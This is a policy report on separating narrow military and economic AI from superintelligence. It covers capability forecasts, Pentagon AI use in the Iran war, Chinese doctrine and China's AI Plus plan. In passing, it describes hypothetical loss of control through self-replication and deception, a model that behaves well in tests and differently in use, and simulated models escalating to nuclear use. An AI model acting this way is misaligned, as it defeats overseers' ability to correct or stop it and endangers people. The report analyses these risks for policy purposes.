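# Why a nation may pursue narrow military and economic AI and treat superintelligence as a separate risk

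## The argument and the terms it uses

A government can fund artificial intelligence (AI) that guides drones and runs factories and also want a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. These policies are compatible if the two kinds of AI affect the state differently, with the drones and factories making it stronger while a superintelligence might escape its builder's control. Some strategists and AI researchers hold this view, and conclude that a state can compete hard in military and economic AI and still refuse to build superintelligence.

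On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, released a one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence, which drew almost 65,000 signatures. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports building it. Mike Mullen, the retired admiral who chaired the US Joint Chiefs of Staff under Presidents George W. Bush and Barack Obama, signed it. His signature alone does not show what he thinks of AI in weapons, but other signatories explicitly supported useful AI tools while opposing superintelligence. The institute's announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), quotes the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt asking for AI tools that can "help cure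 diseases, strengthen national security". The evangelical leader Johnnie Moore wants powerful tools soon, but no "autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control". Another signatory, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, describes the proposal as a demand for adequate safety measures rather than a ban in the usual sense.

### From narrow AI to superintelligence

A narrow AI is a system trained for one task or domain. The standard example is AlphaGo, which beat the best human players at the board game Go. A military example is software that picks out vehicles in drone footage. Aguirre (2025), a physicist who directs the Future of Life Institute, adds in the book-length essay *Keep the Future Human* that such a system needs retraining before it can do anything new.

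A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task without retraining. ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek, for example, can each draft a contract, write software and summarise intelligence reports. Companies increasingly run these models as agents, which carry out a long series of steps on a computer by themselves.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) matches people across the full range of cognitive work. There is no agreed example, but a hypothetical one is a single system that a firm could use as both its accountant and its head of research, with no loss of quality in either job. Aguirre finds "human-level" a vague standard because it doesn't specify which humans or which tasks, and instead asks whether a system combines high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. This test matters later, in the discussion of where to draw a line.

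Superintelligence goes beyond that, but its definitions differ. Hardin's announcement defines it as AI that can outperform all humans at "most cognitive tasks". *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a game-theoretic paper on whether states could rationally agree to stop, defines it as AI that greatly exceeds human performance in "virtually all economically relevant domains". A system could meet the first definition well before the second, so the choice between them would matter to anyone drafting a law. An example, again hypothetical, is a system that could do the work of a country's entire scientific establishment faster and better than the scientists. Since September 2026, the US executive branch has used "Super Intelligence" as its name for all AI, including AlphaGo, but the lower-case word keeps its older, narrower meaning here.

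Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their interests. For example, operators might notice a system pursuing the wrong objective and order a shutdown, but find that it has already copied itself onto machines they do not run. Roussel and colleagues list self-replication among the possible routes to loss of control, along with deception, manipulation and self-improvement without human intervention. An ordinary malfunction, however lethal, leaves people able to stop the system. If a drone's software mistakes a school for a barracks, the commander can still ground the fleet.

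Supporters of the separation often speak of tool AI instead of narrow AI, but the terms have different meanings. Tool AI stays under human control because it lacks at least one of full autonomy, generality and superhuman capability. A general-purpose model of roughly human ability can therefore count as a tool if people keep making the important decisions. This makes the argument more realistic, since few governments would now give up general-purpose models. It also makes the argument harder to apply, because the most widely used systems fall between narrow systems such as AlphaGo and superintelligence, and they are becoming more capable.

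### What public models can do in late 2026

The most cited measure of that movement comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR rates the difficulty of a task by how long a skilled person needs to finish it. A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes about half the time. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reported that the longest measured horizon in January 2026 was about five hours, on software tasks. Cotra, who has since joined METR, guessed that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, the newer model Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. The estimate was rough, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, but Cotra now thought the January guess was much too low. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving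 rapidly* that public models were still improving quickly at work relevant to AI research, and that progress was becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities are still growing exponentially. On METR's original plot, the time horizon of the best models had doubled every four months, and the update adds tasks that would take people far longer.

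METR's time horizon trend is more certain than any single estimate on it. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the human testers needed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

People who think superintelligence is near mostly argue that AI will speed up AI research. If models can do the work of AI researchers, they can help build better models, which would speed up the research further. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, a forecast from the AI Futures Project, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones.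 They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028. Less than three months earlier, even the most bullish of them gave only a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) influenced them most. METR had unusual access to internal evidence at Anthropic, one of the leading AI developers. According to Lifland and colleagues' summary, Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Outsiders cannot check this properly. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and that much of it allowed more than one interpretation.

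The doubters first argue that models do better on tests than at real work. Developers can train a model intensively on tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as coding and mathematics, but much less easily on tasks where success is vague or slow to show. METR's November report included some tasks of the second kind. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and that its staff judged none of the results useful. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models, including the two in the title, real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee.

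Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes the same point with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate rather than 50%, the time horizons that forecasters extrapolate from benchmarks are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI observed in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's, and the gap is widening. But Naam had little usable data from Anthropic, where METR found the acceleration, so the optimists and the doubters are partly describing different companies.

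A deeper doubt concerns the idea of superintelligence rather than when it will arrive. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) describe AI as transformative, like electricity and the internet, but not a separate species. According to the critical essay *AI is Not Normal Technology*, they find superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized" and expect people and organisations to stay in charge, with controlling AI becoming a growing share of human work.

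None of this evidence settles when superintelligence might arrive, or whether it will, but it does make the possibility worth taking seriously. Even at a fifth of the AI Futures Project's estimate, the chance of having systems that can do all office work within about a year would be several per cent, and states plan for less likely events.

### The four premises

The case for separating the two kinds of AI rests on four claims.

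1. Military and economic applications of AI give a state advantages that it can keep and control.
2. Superintelligence could escape its builder, so being first does not secure the benefit.
3. A state can have the applications without building superintelligence.
4. Rules can tell the two apart, and governments can enforce those rules.

The conclusion is that a state can compete in the applications and restrain superintelligence.

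*The Hopium Wars*, a 2024 essay by Max Tegmark, an AI researcher at MIT and president of the Future of Life Institute, gives an early and clear version of this argument. Tegmark was answering Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who had proposed that a coalition of democracies gain a lead in powerful AI by "scaling quickly" while denying chips to its adversaries. Tegmark calls the result a suicide race because the first side to reach the goal ruins both, whereas the winner of an ordinary arms race comes out ahead of its rival. This is the strongest form of premise 2. In support of premise 1, he observes that today's military AI is already tool AI because commanders do not want to lose control of their weapons.

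Aguirre develops premise 3 more fully in *Engineering the future*, the online version of a chapter of his essay Keep The Future Human. He argues that a society without AGI "may lose surprisingly little", because biologists and engineers with excellent tools can do most of what people hope AGI would do. He admits that some cures would come later and calls this a real cost. He also proposes to national security officials that the US government fund security mechanisms on chips, software that engineers can prove to be secure, and AI for science, instead of a crash project to build AGI. Under this proposal, the US would keep competing and spending, but on different technology.

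A nation has little reason to compete if premise 1 is false, and little reason to hold back if premise 2 is. A reader convinced by Narayanan and Kapoor would drop premise 2 and pursue the applications. Amodei's side also rejects premise 2, but for nearly the opposite reason. According to Tegmark, advocates of a democratic lead agree that smarter-than-human AI could take over, but predict that they will not be the ones to lose control of it. Tegmark and Amodei therefore disagree mainly about how likely a careful front-runner is to keep control, and how much worse it would be to come second to an authoritarian rival.

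If premise 3 is false, a state that accepts premises 1 and 2 may still be unable to pursue narrow AI without advancing superintelligence. The best targeting system or the most productive factory might need increasingly general and autonomous models, so that each sensible purchase brings superintelligence a little closer. Premise 3 looks like the most vulnerable part of the argument, given how much current AI is already general-purpose.

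How much the argument relies on premise 4 depends on how many governments believe premise 2. Tegmark thinks national rules would achieve most of what is needed. Countries adopted safety standards for medicines and aircraft out of self-interest, and a government that expects to lose control of a superintelligence has the same motive to stop its own companies from building one. International coordination could follow. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, however, provides for action against states that go ahead anyway, up to narrowly targeted airstrikes as a last resort, because some leaders may wrongly see a recklessly built superintelligence as a prize. Loss of control would also affect other countries, so domestic rules are insufficient if even one government remains unpersuaded.

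The literature in favour comes from a narrower group than its list of signatories suggests. Tegmark and Aguirre lead the organisation that published the Statement. Two of the seven authors on Roussel and colleagues' paper, including Aguirre, are affiliated with the same organisation. Agreement between these texts is therefore weak evidence that strategists in general have reached the same view, though the overlap does not make the reasoning wrong.

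This report tests premise 1 in the sections on military and economic AI, premise 2 in the section on winning the race, premise 3 in the section on having narrow AI without general AI, and premise 4 in the section on governance proposals. The sections on lobbying and official language then cover companies and governments that speak of all AI as one thing.

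## What states gain from military AI

Applied to war, premise 1 is that AI makes armed forces more effective and stays under the state's control. The 2026 war with Iran tested both parts, because US commanders used AI to help choose thousands of targets. China has included AI in its military doctrine but has not yet used it in a war.

### How AI changes a military task

Armies collect far more information than people can look at. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, US drones sometimes filmed around the clock and nobody watched the footage. The main American remedy is the Maven Smart System, software that the data company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, Maven combines drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents on one map. Computer-vision models mark likely targets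 with a yellow box, and an analyst confirms or rejects the label. Once an operator selects a target, an algorithm uses distance, fuel and time to strike to rank the weapons that could hit it. The operator picks one, orders the attack and watches the result on the same screen.

Much of the time that Project Maven saves was once spent on clerical work. Drew Cukor, a retired Marine colonel and the programme's founding director, said people used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, an Army corps's targeting cell of about 20 people matched a celebrated cell from the Iraq war that had more than 2,000.

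Large language models, added later, let an analyst query the system in plain English, look for patterns across thousands of detections and draft possible courses of action. An anonymous official at the US agency that analyses satellite imagery credited them with a fivefold gain in targeting speed, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. These figures are one official's estimate, and CSIS relied partly on Palantir's own documents, so they deserve some doubt.

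A pilot usually steers an attack drone over a radio link, which the enemy tries to jam. With terminal guidance, the pilot marks the target while the picture is still clear. A chip on the drone then follows that patch of the image from frame to frame and steers towards it, even if the drone loses the link. CSIS researcher Bondar (2025) reported in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* that autonomous navigation raised the success rate of Ukrainian drone attacks from 10–20% to around 70–80%. With this guidance, a person still picks the target. A drone that searches an area and chooses its own target needs no link at all, but the last human decision then comes before launch, when nobody knows exactly what the drone will find.

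In cyber operations, each side tries to find flaws in software before the other does. A model reads the code, predicts which inputs might break it, runs the program on them and checks whether it crashes. It can then write a repair or an attack. In the 2025 final of a contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, such systems found 86% of the flaws that the organisers had planted, as well as 18 real ones.

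### Why a lead does not last

The value of each of these gains depends on what the opponent can do. Suppose a missile crew needs 20 minutes to fire and drive away. An army that cuts the time it takes to find and strike the launcher from 30 minutes to 10 can hit it before it leaves. If the crew learns to leave in 5, the advantage disappears, though both sides have spent money on speed. Terminal guidance is valuable because the enemy jams radio links, but less so once the enemy puts up nets or interceptor drones. A software flaw helps whoever finds it first, until the owner repairs it.

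Gains of this kind are temporary, but an army that declines to speed up is still at a disadvantage against opponents who have done so. Even the richest military shows signs of this pressure. In June 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth put a single manager in charge of almost all US drone programmes. DefenseScoop reported that he justified the change by saying world production of military drones had "skyrocketed" while the United States had been "slow to field these capabilities at scale".

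Allies acquire similar systems too. *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (Chatham House, 2026) reports that NATO bought its own version of Maven in 2025. Premise 1 therefore holds only in a weaker form than its wording suggests. A state can keep its systems, but its lead lasts only until others catch up. The weaker form may still be enough reason for a government to compete, since falling behind is also a relative loss.

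### American strategy and spending

On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered the US military to become an "AI-first" fighting force. The Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Defense Department, issued the order as a memorandum, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*. In it Hegseth calls military AI a race in which "speed wins" and says that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment usually means that an AI system pursues the goals its developers or users intend. Hegseth does not define the word and may only mean that commanders should tolerate unreliable software. Taken literally, though, his statement means that they should field systems whose goals may not quite match their own.

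Hegseth's memorandum calls for the newest commercial models to be in use within 30 days of their public release. Exercises that make no meaningful use of AI face a budget review, and a "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly can waive any requirement not set by statute. Seven projects are meant to lead this effort. Swarm Forge pairs elite units with technology companies to try out new ways of fighting. Agent Network develops AI agents for work "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it. GenAI.mil offers leading commercial models to three million soldiers and civilian staff.

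The order's unclassified text does not mention AGI or superintelligence, so on paper Hegseth is competing in applications, which the separation argument allows. But the order also ties the armed forces to the newest general-purpose models, which matters for premise 3.

The Pentagon's hurry to adopt AI predates Hegseth. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) counts his memorandum as the third such strategy in four years. But the order of priorities has changed. In June President Trump replaced a Biden-era memorandum on AI in national security with a new one, NSPM-11. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a move from "cautious governance first to speed of adoption first".

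The Pentagon has asked for far more money than Congress seems ready to give. In the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026), it requests $102.5 billion for new technology and autonomy, including $53.6 billion for drones and defences against them and $46 billion mainly for government-owned AI computing infrastructure. Other uncrewed systems bring the drone total to more than $74 billion, according to the Department's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026). Sherman (2025) reported in *Pentagon spreads autonomy funding across 348 budget lines in FY-26 request* that the Pentagon had requested $13.4 billion for autonomous and remotely operated systems the year before, although the two categories may not match exactly. The steepest rise would go to a little-known office, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, from $225.9 million to $54.6 billion, according to Bloomberg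 Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026).

The Pentagon wants $16.9 billion of the $53.6 billion to buy uncrewed vehicles and $13.5 billion for logistics in contested areas, so much of the money is not for AI. It wants $4.5 billion for "collaborative autonomy", the item closest to AI software.

The $102.5 billion is also outside the regular annual defence bill. The Pentagon was counting on a separate budget bill, which is probably no longer an option after the Republican losses in November's midterm elections, according to McDougall (2026) in *Blue wave presages a defense-spending showdown*. The Senate Appropriations Committee's summary of the regular bill, *Defense, 2027*, lists $6.2 billion for drones and counter-drone systems, about a twelfth of the request if the totals cover the same things. Even so, the regular bill gives the autonomous warfare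 group an extra $3 billion, more than 13 times its 2026 budget.

Contract figures show the same trend and a similar gap between plans and spending. IBM's *Federal AI Spending in 2026* puts the potential value of the Pentagon's AI contracts at $90.7 billion, which is 98.9% of the federal total and up 1,605% since 2024. Potential value is a ceiling, and the Pentagon may never spend most of it.

On 30 September 2026, Hegseth also announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's 12th combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'*). It would bring the services' scattered drone programmes under one four-star officer. A Pentagon memo of 30 November sets 1 October 2027 as the date for initial operations (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Congress has to authorise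 a new command of this kind, but the officials in charge wrote that Hegseth could delegate existing powers if Congress does not act.

Part of the command's mission is "winning the cost exchange", which means destroying expensive enemy equipment with cheap drones. Hegseth compared the drones to the English longbows that beat French armour at Agincourt in 1415. But the United States owns much of the world's most expensive armour, and cheap drones also help Iran and other poorer opponents. The United States may therefore be adopting them partly to limit its losses.

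### AI in the war with Iran

US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, which began on 28 February. CSIS calls this a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. By the 38th day the total had passed 13,000, according to the Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, said AI tools turned work that "used to take hours and sometimes even days into seconds" (DefenseScoop, *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran*).

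Some of the gains were defensive. The head of Air Force special operations said AI had cut the time it takes threat intelligence to reach a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. A warning half an hour late may be useless to a pilot, so this could be more valuable than a longer list of targets.

Maven was running Anthropic's model Claude at the time, although the Pentagon had already fallen out with the company over limits on Claude's military use. The Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare* cites Washington Post sources who said that Maven and Claude together suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. It is less certain how far people relied on those suggestions, and Chatham House cautioned in March that the details of Maven's use in Iran were unclear. Most of the favourable claims come from commanders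 and contractors, and none includes a comparison with what the same forces could have done without AI. The number of Maven users has nonetheless grown, from about 20,000 in May 2025 to more than 100,000 by September 2026, according to Harper (2026), *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*.

Speed did not settle the war. Cooper says US forces achieved their military objectives in under 40 days. But *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that nearly nine months after the first strikes, Iran was still attacking US forces in the region and the Strait of Hormuz was effectively under blockade. By July, Cooper had reportedly told Washington that his forces had almost run out of listed targets. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory".

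Maven did roughly what its builders designed it to do, so I would not count the stalemate as evidence against premise 1's claim that AI makes forces more effective. The stalemate does limit the claim's importance, because faster strikes are an advantage only when more strikes would help. Whether they would was a political question that targeting systems were not designed to address.

### China and "intelligentized" warfare

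Chinese doctrine divides modern war into three stages. Mechanised forces depend on engines and armour. Informatised forces connect their sensors and weapons through networks, and "intelligentized" forces add AI throughout, from supply to command. In its 2019 defence white paper, *China's National Defense in the New Era*, the Chinese government wrote that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon" but admitted that the People's Liberation Army still lagged far behind the world's leading militaries. Xi Jinping called for faster development of unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities at the Communist Party's 2022 congress.

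*Battlefield Singularity* (Kania, 2017), a study for the Center for a New American Security, describes how AlphaGo's 2016 victory over the Go champion Lee Sedol impressed Chinese strategists. They saw that AI could outplay people in a contest resembling command, and some expected a battlefield "singularity", at which combat becomes too fast for human minds to follow. The term is narrower here than in debates about superintelligence, because the strategists were describing fast machines in a war that people had started for their own purposes.

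The Pentagon's 2022 report on Chinese military power describes a more practical form of the doctrine, which the PLA calls multi-domain precision warfare. AI and large data sets help commanders find weak points in an opponent's network of sensors, headquarters and weapons. Forces on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in cyberspace then strike those points together. An opponent that depends heavily on a system such as Maven would have more to lose from such an attack.

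*Harnessed Lightning* (Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy, 2021) examined 343 AI contracts among more than 66,000 PLA procurement records from 2020, and estimated that the PLA was spending over $1.6 billion a year on AI-related equipment. Nearly all of the contracts were for narrow AI. Autonomous vehicles made up the largest group, and other contracts covered intelligence analysis, maintenance and electronic warfare. A newer military vehicle, the P60, uses DeepSeek, a Chinese general-purpose model, according to a Reuters investigation published in October 2025. The state arms maker Norinco presented the P60 in February 2025, and it can carry out support tasks by itself at 50 kilometres an hour.

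Tenders and trade-show vehicles reveal little about how well these systems work in the field. The PLA last fought a major war in 1979, against Vietnam, so it has almost no combat data of its own to train or test models. In his January memorandum, Hegseth lists two decades of "combat-proven operational data" among the American advantages that no other military can replicate. Yet the white paper and the memorandum both support buying more AI. The Chinese government wants to catch up and Hegseth wants to stay ahead, so each has a reason to buy more whenever the other does.

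### Errors, escalation and command

On the first day of the Iran war, a bomb or missile destroyed much of an elementary school in the city of Minab. O'Connor counts 156 civilians killed, including 120 children, while Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, puts the toll above 170. US officials have told reporters that American forces were responsible. According to press accounts, the causes were old intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, but the Pentagon has not published its findings, so how much AI contributed is unknown. Overwhelmed people also make such mistakes without AI, as in 1988, when the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people.

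An army that strikes more targets at the same error rate makes more mistakes. If one target in a hundred is wrong, 100 strikes a day produce one mistake on average and 1,000 produce ten. The army also has less time to catch them. A thousand strikes in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, although each target can get a longer review because teams can work in parallel and planners choose many targets before a war begins. CSIS says Maven speeds up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor", but Feldstein thinks review time is now so short that mistakes are inevitable.

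The little historical evidence available favours Feldstein. In *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi (2026) found no sign that the early use of Maven's algorithms in Somalia reduced civilian harm. The Pentagon keeps secret which strikes used the algorithms, so linking them to particular deaths is difficult. Maven's role is clearer in a case from Syria, during the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. It detected a vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. According to the survivor, the men inside were farm labourers on their way home, and two of them died. The US military rejected his claim of civilian harm. If he is right, people misjudged who was in a vehicle that the software had correctly detected.

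Over-reliance is harder to measure. An operator who has seen a system get 200 targets right will probably look less closely at the next one. In her analysis for the Washington Institute, Air Force officer Patricia Brennan wants analysts to know when to question a recommendation. That is difficult if the system also selected the evidence they see. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, puts more weight on checking strikes afterwards. An army that never assesses its strikes can't tell whether AI has made them better or worse.

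Systems also fail when conditions differ from their training data. *Four Battlegrounds* (Scharre, 2023) describes how US Marines tried to sneak past a DARPA system that had been trained for days to detect people. Two somersaulted for 300 metres and two hid under a cardboard box. They got through because the system had learned to recognise people walking. An enemy at war has strong reason to look for similar tricks.

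Testing and command rules can reduce all of these failures. An army can test a system against people who are trying to fool it, restrict where and for how long a weapon may operate, and require an officer to approve each target. In the US, the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 sorts weapons by their level of autonomy and calls for appropriate human judgment over the use of force. Its terms need work because, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, "autonomous weapons" still has no settled meaning. But officers can switch off a target recogniser that proves faulty, so even a terrible error falls short of the loss of control in premise 2.

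Armies are less certain to take that trouble, and the race gives them a reason not to. Hegseth's memorandum lists test and evaluation among the "blockers" that officials must eliminate. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) has asked the Pentagon whether its autonomous warfare group has dedicated staff to address civilian harm when it develops, tests and fields weapons. Lewis says militaries rarely ask for features that would protect civilians, and so don't get them.

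Escalation is a harder case, because no state can test the other side's systems. If two fleets have defences that fire automatically when they detect an incoming drone, a false alarm on one ship could draw return fire within seconds, before either government knows what happened. Each navy could still switch off its own weapons, but it could not take back the shots or make the other side stop. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had five language models run simulated countries. All five escalated at times in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases models launched nuclear weapons. This result is a good argument for keeping people in charge of any decision to widen a war, although those models are now old and a simulation is not a real crisis. Rules between states would help too, since restraint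 by one side is worth more when the other side is also restrained.

AI agents built on general-purpose models are the hardest kind of military AI to govern with ordinary command rules. Testers can learn where a target recogniser fails because it does only one job. An agent that helps plan a campaign can do many, and under Hegseth's 30-day rule a new model may replace the old one before testers understand it. If such a model also pursued goals that its users did not intend, it might behave well in tests and differently in use. Tolerating imperfect alignment makes a target recogniser somewhat less accurate, but in agents that run much of the kill chain it starts to bring the danger in premise 2 into the armed forces.

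## What states gain from economic AI, and whether China also seeks AGI

A faster targeting system loses much of its value once the enemy has one too, but a factory that uses AI to waste less steel keeps saving steel after its rivals do the same. This makes the economic half of premise 1 easier to support than the military half, though AI still has to produce the gains and the state has to be able to keep them. China has set numerical targets for the use of AI, while the United States has put more effort into selling American AI abroad. Whether China is also trying to build AGI matters for the later premises, because American officials who believe it is will be harder to persuade to hold back.

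### Diffusion and national power

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that national power depends less on who invents a major technology than on who spreads it through the economy fastest. His book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) is about general-purpose technologies, such as electricity. Ding told The Wire China that these technologies keep improving and have many uses. They also need complementary changes before they yield much benefit. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with one big electric motor gained little at first. The large gains came decades later, when engineers gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory floor. Thousands of firms had to make changes like that, which required many competent engineers and managers. The country that invents a technology may not have them.

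In Ding's case from the late 19th century, the United States overtook Britain as the foremost industrial power, although Germany was the leading inventor. Germany was also catching up with Britain. It was stronger in science and dominated the newest science-based industry, chemicals, where its firms made most of the world's synthetic dyes by 1914. Ding attributes America's success to machine tools, which cut metal so precisely that workers could assemble a product from interchangeable parts without filing each one to fit. American firms spread the technique from guns to sewing machines, bicycles and cars. By one estimate that Ding uses, American industry was more than twice as machine-intensive in 1907 as British or German industry. He traces the difference to technical schools that trained large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers, and to common standards for parts such as screws.

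The United States also had a huge home market, cheap raw materials and expensive labour, all of which gave firms reasons to buy machines. The case is therefore stronger evidence for the claim that invention was not enough than for the claim that diffusion decided the outcome.

If Ding is right, economic AI fits premise 1 well. A rival can copy a model or steal its weights (the numbers it learns in training) much faster than it can train a workforce and reorganise thousands of firms. By the same reasoning, Chinese companies give away less than it seems when they publish models for anyone to download.

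Ding thinks the United States is better at diffusion, while CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thinks China is spreading AI through its society faster. China seems to be behind in ordinary business computing but ahead where AI runs machines. In DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a collection of expert comments, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China cites a Chinese state think tank's estimate that about 28% of Chinese organisations' computing runs on cloud services, against roughly 60% in the United States. This supports Ding, since a firm that already rents computing power can add AI more easily. In the same collection, however, the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang reports that robotaxis operate in more than 20 Chinese cities but only six American ones. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that factories in China installed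 more than half of the world's new industrial robots in 2024.

### China's AI Plus policy

In August 2025 China's cabinet, the State Council, published AI Plus, its plan for spreading AI (State Council, 2025). The name recalls Internet Plus, a 2015 policy. Geopolitechs (2025), a newsletter on technology policy, uses the example of a restaurant to explain the difference. Under Internet Plus, an app connected the restaurant to more customers but the food stayed the same, while AI Plus is supposed to change the work itself.

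The policy covers six fields:

- **Science and technology:** large models for scientific research, and faster conversion of discoveries into products.
- **Industry:** AI in design, production and supply chains, as well as farm drones and robots.
- **Consumption:** AI phones and computers, connected cars, smart homes and digital assistants.
- **Public well-being:** virtual teachers, help with medical diagnosis, care for the elderly and retraining for workers.
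- **Governance:** automated paperwork, disaster warnings, policing, and closer monitoring of the internet.
- **Global cooperation:** open-source AI, help for poorer countries and a leading role for the United Nations in setting rules.

The fifth field of AI Plus includes using AI for "maintaining and shaping national security", so the policy has security aims as well as economic ones. A government that wants to watch its citizens more closely also counts this use of AI as a gain.

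China's State Council wants "new generation smart terminal devices and intelligent agents" to pass a 70% adoption rate by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The devices include connected cars, phones, computers, robots, home appliances and wearables. This goal is narrower and vaguer than putting AI into 90% of the economy by 2030, which is how American commentators often describe the main target. The State Council also wants China to become an "intelligent economy and smart society" by 2035, but gave no percentage for that goal.

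The State Council did not explain what the 70% and 90% are percentages of. The United States Studies Centre in Sydney found no guidance on how officials will measure adoption, and Geopolitechs assumes that the figures refer to people. Suppose the owner of a noodle shop buys a phone with a built-in AI assistant. The shop has adopted AI if officials count devices, but if they count businesses that rely on agents, the owner must also let an agent do work such as ordering flour. If officials count devices, China may need little more than for people to replace their old phones to reach the targets. The Manila Times (2026) reported in July that a Chinese planning official expected AI phones and computers to outsell other models for the first time in 2026.

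Ministries and local governments carry out most of the policy, and they may adapt it to their own conditions. In January 2026, for example, the industry ministry (MIIT) and seven other central bodies published a plan for factories, the *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative*. The south-western city of Chongqing has its own five-year AI plan, which focuses on AI agents for particular industries and on embodied AI, meaning AI in robots and other machines that act in the physical world.

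The country also has more than 30 national pilot bases, according to Xinhua's *China's AI evolving fast from pilot to application* (2026). A pilot base lets suppliers try their products in real workplaces, checks which ones work and turns the successes into standards for other firms. An industrial internet company is building one in Jinan to test software for product design, production control and management in 20 demonstration projects. Pilot bases are close to what Ding's theory recommends because they lower the cost of adopting AI for ordinary firms.

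Local governments had tried similar schemes for almost a decade before AI Plus, but experts quoted in Jamestown Foundation's *‘AI +’ Initiatives Multiply After Years of Experimentation* called current efforts superficial. National targets can also encourage waste. Schaefer describes how local governments raced to build data centres to meet them, often without checking whether anyone needed the centres or whether the local grid could power them. The central government has since tightened control over where data centres go. The same local officials now have adoption targets to meet, and the vague definition lets them count generously.

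### Doubts about the target, and results so far

Singer (2025) predicted in *China Wants to Integrate AI Into 90 Percent of Its Economy*, a week after China released the policy, that the country would probably fall short. Singer studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank in Washington. He accepts that Internet Plus worked. The central government announced what it wanted, local governments and private investors paid for hundreds of attempts, and enough succeeded to change the economy. He doubts the method will work again.

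Singer's first reason is a shortage of funding. Venture capital for Chinese AI start-ups fell by nearly half in early 2025, and the $4.7 billion raised in the second quarter was the lowest in a decade. Investors feared slow growth, geopolitical tension and a government that had shown it would crush innovative companies for ideological reasons. Local governments, deep in debt, could not fully replace them. The second reason is that AI is harder to install than a payment app. Mobile payments already worked when Chinese companies began to spread them, so the companies mainly needed money to attract users. A hospital that wants to use a language model may need years to adapt it to medical procedures, regulations and existing computer systems.

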